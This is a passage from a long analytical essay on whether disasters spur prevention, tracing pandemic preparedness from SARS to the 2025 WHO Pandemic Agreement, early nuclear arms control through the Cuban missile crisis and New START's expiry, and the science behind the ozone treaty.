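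Many people who work on pandemics describe a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily while an outbreak frightens voters and cut back when it ends. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up after Ebola, used the phrase in September 2019 and warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The first known Covid-19 cases appeared about three months later. Vincent Cheng and other microbiologists in Hong Kong had given a more specific warning in 2007, when they wrote that the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the trade in exotic animals for food in southern China, were a "time bomb".

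### SARS and the International Health Regulations

SARS, a severe pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It made more than 8,000 people ill and killed more than 770. Chinese officials did not tell WHO about it until February 2003. The delay broke no international rule, because the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

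In 1995, health ministers asked WHO to revise the International Health Regulations, but the work was still unfinished when SARS spread eight years later. They completed it two years after that. The 2005 version requires a state to tell WHO within 24 hours about any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease. WHO may also act on unofficial reports, so a government can no longer keep an outbreak off WHO's agenda by not reporting it.

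The regulations also required every state to build a basic capacity to detect and contain outbreaks by 2012. This was the expensive part, but the regulations provided no money for it and set no penalties for missing the deadline. By late 2014, only 64 of 196 states reported having this capacity. SARS had produced a lasting change in the law but had done much less to produce the laboratories and staff that the law required.

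SARS vaccine research also lost support once the outbreak ended. People with SARS rarely infected others before they looked ill, so doctors could stop the disease by isolating patients, and it was gone by the summer of 2003. Companies then had little reason to develop a vaccine. A team in Texas had one ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find anyone to fund the trials.

### H1N1 and the charge of overreaction

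In April 2009 doctors in Mexico and the United States found a new strain of H1N1 influenza, and in June WHO declared a pandemic. France bought 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. Most patients had only a mild illness, and politicians in the Council of Europe accused WHO of spreading unjustified fear. The medical journal BMJ reported that some of the scientists who had advised WHO on influenza had taken money from drug companies.

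In 2011 a review committee appointed by WHO and led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. The pandemic was also less clearly mild than critics assumed. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a 2012 study estimated the true number at around 280,000, most of them people under 65. An ordinary influenza season kills roughly as many people, but they are much older.

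Prevention did little to keep the death toll low. In the United States, most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, so a deadlier virus would have killed a great many people before the doses came. H1N1 was a near miss, but many politicians remembered it as a false alarm. Fineberg's committee concluded that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic and proposed a $100 million emergency fund for WHO, which governments did not create. The United States had handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile and hardly replaced them, so it began the Covid-19 pandemic with around 12 million.

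### Ebola and the inquiries

WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August, when the disease had killed almost a thousand people. WHO had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15. Emails that the Associated Press later published show that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. Criticism of WHO over H1N1 may also have made it more cautious, though nobody has proved this. More than 11,000 people died before the epidemic ended in 2016.

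Several expert panels then investigated. A commission at the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost the world an average of $60 billion a year, and proposed spending $4.5 billion a year to reduce the danger. On these figures, the spending would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5 percent of the losses. In 2017 the health policy researcher Suerie Moon and her colleagues compared seven of the panels' reports and found that they largely agreed on what to do, and that governments had done too little of it.

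But governments did take some action after Ebola. WHO created a single emergency programme and, in 2015, the $100 million fund that Fineberg's committee had suggested four years earlier. In 2017 several governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to pay for vaccines that companies would not develop alone. By January 2020 it was funding work on Covid-19 vaccines. Some of those vaccines used a method of stabilising a coronavirus protein that scientists had worked out while studying MERS, a relative of SARS. The institutions and the science lasted better than the budgets, so it is too simple to say that the world neglected pandemics after each scare.

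### The money

American budgets let us check for the cycle more closely. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the main programme, Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP), which gives grants to 62 state, local and territorial health departments. The programme is their only federal source of preparedness money, according to CDC's summary, *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP)* (2026).

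| Fiscal year | What had happened | PHEP grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | September 11 attacks and anthrax letters | $940 million |
| 2013 | H1N1, four years earlier | $584 million |
| 2016 | Ebola, two years earlier | $651 million |
| 2020 | Covid-19 just beginning | $675 million |
| 2023 | Covid-19 emergency ending | $735 million |
| 2026 | Three years later | $735 million |

The figures for 2002 and 2016 come from Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. The 2013 figure comes from *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, a sheet by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It counts the grants awarded that year and may not be strictly comparable. The 2023 figure comes from Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2024). A separate programme for hospitals shrank even faster, from $515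 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2016.

Congress gave health departments their largest preparedness grants after terrorist attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the 2002 grant was larger than the grant in any year since the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed over a million Americans. Prices have risen by about 80 percent since 2002, so the grant now buys less than half of what it bought then. It also buys less than it did in 2020, because it has grown by 9 percent since then while prices have risen by about a quarter.

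Congress voted about $7.7 billion in emergency money for H1N1, $5.4 billion for Ebola, and $8.3 billion in the first of its many laws on Covid-19. This money had to be spent quickly, and then it stopped. Trust for America's Health, an advocacy group that wants to raise the grant to $1 billion, argues that health departments can't keep trained staff on short-term supplements. The argument is convincing, since an epidemiologist with a one-year contract will look for another job. Forgetfulness was only part of the reason for the grant's decline. Congress also cut most domestic programmes between 2011 and 2013, and a health department that built a laboratory in 2003 did not need to build it again.

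### The ranking of 2019

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 using 140 questions on subjects such as laboratories and emergency plans. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. On 26 February 2020 President Trump showed the ranking to reporters to reassure them.

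| Country | Rank in 2019 | Reported Covid-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | about 1,050 |
| Britain | 2 | about 1,100 |
| Netherlands | 3 | about 660 |
| Australia | 4 | about 35 |
| Canada | 5 | about 410 |
| Thailand | 6 | about 1 |
| South Korea | 9 | about 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | about 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | under 1 |

Early studies found that countries with higher scores on the index had reported more deaths. Rich countries score well, but they also have older populations and more international travellers, so they suffered more deaths, and they test more, so they recorded more of them. A 2022 study in The Lancet adjusted for age and several other differences among 177 countries and still found no clear relation between the index and infections or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower, however, where people trusted each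 other more. The researchers estimated that infections might have been 40 percent lower if people everywhere had trusted each other as much as Danes do, provided that trust was the cause.

In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and his colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the index. They found that countries with higher scores did better when compared on age-adjusted excess deaths, which are deaths above the normal number and include those that governments failed to report. Some of these researchers had helped to build the index, but excess deaths are a better measure than reported ones. The two studies can both be partly right if the index separates strong health systems from weak ones but can't show which of the strong ones will perform well.

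The index gave countries an average score of only 40 and concluded that none was fully prepared. It also gave the United States very low marks for access to health care and public confidence in government. But it averaged these marks with many others, so high marks for things like laboratories could offset them, even though good laboratories can't make up for people refusing to follow advice. Britain made a different mistake. Its official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" because its plans had concentrated on influenza.

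### Places that remembered SARS

Taiwan is the best example of a government that learned from a crisis. After SARS killed dozens of people there, the government built an epidemic command centre and stockpiled masks. On 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the new pneumonia in Wuhan, Taiwanese inspectors began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. Covid-19 killed seven people in Taiwan in 2020. SARS had also spread in Hong Kong, Singapore and Vietnam, and they too had few Covid-19 deaths that year.

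Canada is an exception to the pattern of countries hit by SARS handling Covid-19 better. SARS killed 44 people there, more than in any other country outside Asia, and a public inquiry told the government to act on a new disease before the science was certain. Ontario stockpiled 55 million respirator masks and then let them expire. By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed about 80 times as many people per head in Canada as in New Zealand, which had almost no experience of SARS. New Zealand and Taiwan are both islands and could control who came in, which may explain their low death rates better than memory of SARS does.

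After SARS, China built an electronic system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but it did not change how it treated people who brought bad news. When COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, local officials discouraged doctors from using the system, and the police reprimanded the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues.

Experience can also prepare people for only part of the next disaster. Hong Kong's residents put on masks at once in 2020, but many of its oldest people were unvaccinated when the Omicron variant arrived two years later, and about 9,000 people died within a few months. South Korea's experience suggests that an outbreak improves preparedness most when it reveals a specific fault. The country had few SARS cases, but MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and slow testing held back the response. The government then changed the law to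 let private laboratories use new tests in an emergency, and in early 2020 South Korea was testing far more people than the United States.

### Whether Covid-19 was a focusing event

Commentators began calling Covid-19 a focusing event in its first months. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) checked whether it met the definition written by Thomas Birkland, one of the paper's co-authors. Covid-19 was plainly harmful and rare, but it failed the other criteria because it took weeks to reach the United States, was not confined to one place or community, and was known to officials as a danger before the public knew.

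They then measured attention by counting mentions of Covid-19, SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza in the Congressional Record and The New York Times for each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They estimated how these counts changed with the number of cases in each outbreak. A rise of one standard deviation in Covid-19 cases, about 1.7 million a quarter, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the Congressional Record and over 300 percent more stories in the Times.

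These percentages are probably too low. Regressions of this type normally predict the logarithm of a count, so the coefficient of 0.706 for Congress means about twice as many entries (e^0.706 ≈ 2), and the coefficient of 3.394 for the newspaper means about 30 times as many stories. Either way, Covid-19 got far more attention than any earlier outbreak.

Much of that attention went to relief. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven federal laws on Covid-19 from March to August 2020, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. Congress did learn in a narrow sense, since it soon corrected its small-business loan scheme after owners complained. During the H1N1 pandemic, too, Congress mostly passed funding for vaccines. When a disaster lasts for years, politicians spend the period of greatest attention coping with it.

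The H5N1 strain of avian influenza never infected more than about 120 people in a year, but its cases clearly affected the congressional agenda. Because it spread slowly, officials had time to reorganise their emergency plans and revise the laws on liability for harm caused by vaccines. They were preparing for a pandemic that had not happened, which counts against the claim that it takes a crisis to make people act, although the recent memory of SARS must have helped.

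The study covers only the first nine months of the pandemic, and DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to reform public health once the worst was over. Congress passed modest reforms in December 2022, creating a White House office for pandemic preparedness and requiring Senate confirmation for future heads of the CDC. Nine months later, it let parts of its main preparedness law expire.

### Learning from a disputed disaster

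People still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and China has not released the data that might settle the question. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, by contrast, investigators could explain roughly what had gone wrong within months, though they later revised the details. If Covid-19 came from animals at a market, governments should regulate the wildlife trade, and if it escaped from a laboratory, they should regulate research. A government could sensibly do both, but supporters of each theory tend to treat the other side's remedy as a distraction.

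Americans also disagree about whether officials did too little or too much. Congress never set up an independent commission like the one on the September 11 attacks. A House subcommittee investigated instead, and its Republican majority and Democratic minority published separate conclusions in December 2024. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently limited the powers of public health officials, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. In August 2025 HHS cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type most widely used against Covid-19 in the United States.

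Supporters of these decisions would say that they had learned from the pandemic. Some had good reasons. Schools in parts of the United States stayed closed long after those in much of Europe had reopened, and many children fell behind. The crisis made large changes possible, as Friedman said crises do, but several incompatible ideas were available, and some of those who used the opportunity wanted governments to be able to do less in the next pandemic.

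### The Pandemic Agreement

The main international response to Covid-19 was a treaty. Negotiations began after a special meeting of WHO's members in December 2021 and missed their first deadline in May 2024. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that on the final day, after more than 24 hours of work, the negotiators still disagreed about technology transfer. Some wanted companies to share their methods only voluntarily, while others wanted stronger obligations. The members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, with a footnote defining "mutually agreed" transfers as those "willingly undertaken".

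The Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025) requires each party to make and carry out plans to prevent outbreaks and to watch for new diseases in people and animals. Each party must also strengthen its health system, protect its health workers and regularly assess its own readiness. But the duty to make prevention plans is "subject to the availability of resources", and the duty to maintain a resilient health system applies only "within the means and resources at its disposal". A finance minister could therefore cut a surveillance programme without clearly breaking the treaty. Rich countries had wanted more detailed rules on prevention, and poorer ones resisted them. Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, points out that the compromise provides for non-binding guidance and guarantees no new money. The agreement therefore repeats the main weakness of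 the 2005 regulations.

The Pandemic Agreement's most concrete promise is that drug companies that join a new system for sharing pathogens would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines and other medical products they make during a pandemic, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. In return, they would get quick access to samples and genetic sequences. The idea goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of avian influenza because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members agreed on a similar exchange for influenza in 2011.

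The United States will not take part in the Pandemic Agreement. It had been WHO's largest contributor before formally leaving on 22 January 2026. HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio* justifies the withdrawal by citing WHO's failures during Covid-19 and says that all American funding for its work has ended. In July 2025 the United States had also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations that created a new, higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) wrongly claims that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. Under the regulations, WHO can only make recommendations, which states may ignore.

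No other country has joined the agreement either, because it opens for signature only after WHO's members adopt an annex on the pathogen-sharing system. They were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026 but asked for another year. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that in July developed countries wanted users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries objected that nobody could then make a company share a vaccine it had made from their data. After the September round, Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that delegates saw their positions converging but had not settled what a state must do when it finds a dangerous pathogen, or even which pathogens the system would cover.

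Covid-19 is a useful test of The Option Space's conditions for a treaty after a shock. It harmed every country and WHO was available to host the talks, but its cause was disputed and the politics were hostile. The treaty came slowly and was incomplete, which fits the blog's account fairly well. But negotiators are stuck on the annex because they disagree about who will get vaccines in the next pandemic, a problem they would face even if everyone agreed on how the last one began. The governments that signed the Chernobyl conventions did not have to divide anything so valuable.

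The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex, though the negotiators reported "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They plan three more rounds by March and hope to have the annex ready for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

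## Nuclear weapons from the first warnings to the Cuban missile crisis

Nobody seriously disputed what had happened at Hiroshima, whereas people still argue about how Covid-19 began and how dangerous it was. On 6 August 1945 a single American bomb destroyed most of the city, and three days later another destroyed much of Nagasaki. The two bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. If a clear demonstration of danger is enough to make governments act, they should have brought nuclear weapons under control soon afterwards. They had also had warnings, since a few physicists had worried about such a weapon for more than a decade.

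### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilárd's patent

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the meeting in the journal *Nature*, called this a "timely word of warning".

Rutherford's remark was more reasonable than it sounds, though it has become a standard example of an expert proved wrong. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, points out that Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy. The post also describes an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford knew neutrons might work better, and played the idea down to postpone a terrible new weapon. If Jenkin is right,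 Rutherford was not complacent. But Jenkin's argument is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said much the same in public whether or not he was hiding his fears.

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, was less willing to dismiss atomic power. That autumn he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself and grow. One neutron would produce two, then four, and after 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later asked the British government to keep it secret.

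The War Office's director of artillery, Coombes (1935), replied that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the Admiralty accepted the specification in February 1936, after Szilárd warned of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

The War Office had a good case. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Restricted Data, found that the patent did not describe a workable bomb or reactor. Szilárd did not know of any suitable element. One reaction he suggested, in beryllium, would have used more energy than it released, and others depended on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. On 21 December 1938, Szilárd wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That month, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could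 split uranium atoms, a process called fission. When Szilárd heard in January, he cabled to have the patent reinstated.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

By then Szilárd was in New York and wanted physicists to keep quiet about whether fission released more neutrons. His colleague Enrico Fermi responded, "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilárd recalls that he and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

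Fermi's estimate may have been fair on the evidence he had, and he and Szilárd disagreed mainly about how to act on that estimate. Szilárd wrote that both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

*Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart's account of what followed, describes how Szilárd came close to succeeding. He and a few friends proposed that physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark share their results privately and delay publishing them. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost the credit for a discovery. Leading British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and Fermi said he would accept the majority's decision. The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric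 Joliot's group in Paris.

Szilárd wrote to Joliot in February 1939 and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. In March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. When a cable proposing secrecy finally came, the French answered that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American press release had convinced them that a group in Washington had already announced similar results. The Washington group had seen a different and much less important kind of neutron.

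Joliot's group had other reasons to refuse. Weart reports that Joliot believed in open science and that his team wanted to publish first to help win money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing. They thought a bomb was many years away, and that papers passed around four countries would reach Germany anyway. Every laboratory had an incentive to publish before the others, so the pact faced a collective action problem even though nearly everyone involved feared Hitler.

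On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support research on uranium.

A similar plan succeeded a year later. In June 1940, while German troops were defeating France, the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which withheld the sensitive ones. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier. The physicists had understood the danger of fission for more than a year, but it took a war to make them accept censorship. They still acted early, before anyone had built a bomb.

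Fermi had also reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and chose heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

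Meanwhile Szilárd was urging the United States to study the bomb. He drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that such weapons might be possible. Szilárd feared the bomb, but he was even more afraid that only Germany would have it.

### Warnings before Hiroshima

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned how far the American and British project had gone. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, said in lectures published by The New York Review of Books that Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to collapse after the war and an arms race to follow. Bohr wanted Roosevelt to raise the problem with Stalin while the two countries were still allies, and to offer scientific cooperation in return for openness about anything that might threaten world security. In a July 1944 memorandum, later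 made public in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security".

Roosevelt listened sympathetically to Bohr that August, but Churchill had already given him a hostile reception. In September the two leaders initialled a note rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb to reach an international agreement (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). They also ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed a private approach to Stalin, not a public announcement.

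Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so Churchill was protecting less of a secret than he believed. But Stalin had also started a small project of his own, and a friendly conversation, which nobody tried, might not have persuaded him to stop it.

In April 1945 Stimson (1945), the secretary of war, told the new president, Harry Truman, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that the United States would almost certainly not keep its lead in atomic weapons indefinitely. In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilárd and their chairman, the physicist James Franck, made the same point more urgently. The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), which historians usually call the Franck Report, predicted that the American monopoly would last no more than a few years and that an arms race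 was certain without international control. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust an American promise to give the weapon up.

A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, disagreed with the Franck committee. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they did not believe any technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. Both groups could have been right, because the panel was arguing about how to end the war and the committee mainly about what would come after it.

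### The plan for international control

After Hiroshima, governments quickly put nuclear weapons on the agenda. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. The American proposal came from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, a public power administrator. Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential scientist.

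The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors in a nationally owned plant would have to notice small thefts and guess the owner's intentions. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do only safer work, such as medical research. This would make inspection much easier, because any mine or enrichment plant the authority did not own would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for.

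The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would notice at once and have perhaps a year to respond before it had many bombs. The United States would give up its weapons in stages.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations in June. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape them. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing bombs within three months, and deal with enforcement later.

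Each side had a serious objection to the other's plan. The Soviet government expected the United States and its friends to have a majority on the new authority, which would own mines and factories inside the Soviet Union. Without the veto, that majority could also vote to punish the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Americans would still have the bomb. The Americans objected that under Gromyko's plan they would destroy their weapons with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began testing more atomic bombs in the Pacific.

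Ten members of the commission voted for the American plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted. Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's additions had made agreement harder. They were probably right, but Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, before either plan existed. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, much as the Franck committee had predicted.

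### Why shared fear was not enough

Two governments can both dread an arms race and still arm. Suppose neither wants to cheat, and each values mutual disarmament at 10, an arms race at 0, and being the only one to disarm at −100. If a government thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its rival will keep its word, disarming is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it will arm. It would have to be more than about 91 percent sure of its rival to disarm.

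In the ten-country example, a crisis could break the deadlock by making the danger look larger, but that may not help here. If the bomb becomes twice as frightening, both values may double, to 20 and −200, and each government still has to be 91 percent sure that the other will comply. Verification helps much more. If inspectors would catch nine cheats out of ten early enough for the other side to rearm, the required confidence drops to 50 percent.

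But the inspections that would have reassured the Americans threatened the Soviet Union, which was weaker in nuclear weapons and relied on secrecy to hide it. Hiroshima is therefore evidence against the claim that a crisis is enough to make people act. It produced enormous attention, a detailed proposal and a forum to discuss it in, but not the political conditions that Kingdon's policy window also requires.

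### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for several days both governments thought war was possible. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the nuclear missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

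The crisis killed very few people, but it came closer to disaster than the public or even Kennedy knew. The Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an American invasion. American ships also dropped small depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo until another officer talked him out of it.

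The crisis had a fairly clear effect on communications. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast his final answer on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Both had proposed faster communication between leaders in disarmament plans earlier in 1962, so the idea predated the crisis. The hotline was cheap, and neither side had to trust the other to benefit from it.

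The crisis is a weaker explanation for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. People had been demanding a ban since 1954, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Researchers later found that children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from the tests. Formal talks began in 1958, and the three countries stopped testing for nearly three years until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

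The talks kept failing over underground tests, which seismologists could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The treaty needed no inspectors because other countries could detect the banned tests from a distance. Khrushchev rejected the proposal, then accepted a very similar treaty the following summer.

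The crisis may well have changed Khrushchev's mind. Kennedy wrote to him on the day it ended that they might now make progress on a test ban. But Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was building its own bomb, and both superpowers had just finished large series of tests. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, but governments were already negotiating one because the public feared fallout.

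Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing the treaty, and they did so underground. They drew different lessons from the near miss. Kennedy spoke publicly about the need to avoid another confrontation, but Soviet leaders also concluded that they had been forced to retreat because they had too few missiles. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986.

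### The limits in 2026

| Limit | Agreed | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 | Still exists, with newer technology |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | In force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Limits on missile defences | 1972 | Ended after the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Ban on intermediate-range land-based missiles | 1987 | Ended in 2019 |
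| Ban on all nuclear tests | 1996 | Never came into force |
| New START, limiting long-range weapons | 2010 | Expired in February 2026 |

The two agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis have lasted more than sixty years. They were unusually easy to keep, because a hotline gives nobody a reason to cheat and other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the air. The later treaties that cut the American and Soviet arsenals required much more of governments, including inspections of their missile bases, which Soviet leaders had resisted for decades. The number of warheads in the world fell by more than 80 percent from its 1986 peak.

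Those treaties ended even though they provided for inspections. The United States left the 1987 treaty after accusing Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired three years later, leaving no treaty limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

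## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has lasted better than most nuclear treaties. Every country has joined it, and they have made it much stricter. Writers cite it both for and against the claim that people act only after a crisis. Some say that the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica frightened governments into signing. Others say that governments acted on a theory, before anyone had proved that the chemicals had done any harm.

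| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone |
| 1977–78 | The United States passes a law to protect the ozone layer and bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which requires no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| December 1986 | Formal talks on cutting CFCs begin |
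| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | An international panel concludes that CFCs and related chemicals caused the hole |

### A warning from chemistry

The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are neither flammable nor toxic, and by the 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, the chief American negotiator Richard Benedick (2005) recalled that CFCs had passed all the customary industrial safety tests. Nobody had considered how they might affect the ozone layer, high in the atmosphere.

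Molina and Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, realised that CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), and gives it up when it meets a free oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

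ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can go on to destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could measure these reactions in a laboratory. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found one of the main CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and scientists using balloons soon found CFCs in the stratosphere, as predicted. This evidence made the warning credible before anyone had seen any damage.

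The theory was much less clear about how much ozone the world would lose. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of about 16 percent, but in 1984 it predicted only 2 to 4 percent. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant decline over the middle latitudes, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a slight fall. Officials in 1984 therefore had some evidence for staying calm. But the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years, so the lack of damage so far hardly counted against them. CFCs also last for decades in the atmosphere, so governments that waited for damage would have had to live with it for a long time.

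### The ban on spray cans

The United States acted first. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm. The next year regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans. Canada and some Nordic countries adopted similar bans. No disaster or near miss had prompted these bans, so they are a clear case of early action. They were also cheap, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or sell pump sprays, and many American consumers had already stopped buying cans with CFCs.

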